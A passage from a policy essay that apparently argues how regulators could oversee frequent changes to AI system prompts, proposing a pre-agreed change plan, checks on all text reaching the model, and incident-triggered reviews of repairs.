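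One objection to prior review is that configurations change too often. At the rate Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured, OpenAI's Codex would have about 645 releases a year, and no regulator could review each one beforehand. Waiting for permission would also delay urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's overnight edit to ChatGPT's prompt.

The developer and the regulator could answer much of this objection by agreeing in advance on a plan that sets out which kinds of change may go ahead without a separate review, which tests each change must pass, and what results are acceptable. A new instruction about formatting could go live after an automated test and an entry in a log. Removing a safety instruction, or connecting the model to a new source of text, would fall outside the plan and need a fresh assessment. Anthropic has already adopted part of this approach voluntarily by promising to evaluate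 every change to Claude Code's prompt.

The plan would have to cover all the text that reaches the model, not only deliberate prompt edits, because Grok's old instructions returned through other code. The developer could compare that text before and after every software release and hold back any release that changed it unexpectedly.

Developers often can't predict which changes will matter. Anthropic's length limits passed its internal tests, so the company would presumably have classed them as harmless under any plan. Better tests would help, but some faults will always look minor until the product is in use.

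For those faults, the incident itself has to trigger the review. Serious public failures are rare compared with prompt edits, so a regulator could review the repair each time. It could ask for proof that the restored version is identical to the earlier one after a rollback, and for retest results after a forward fix. The duty should depend on how serious the incident was, not on whether the company took the product offline. Otherwise a developer could avoid the review by leaving the faulty product running during the repair.
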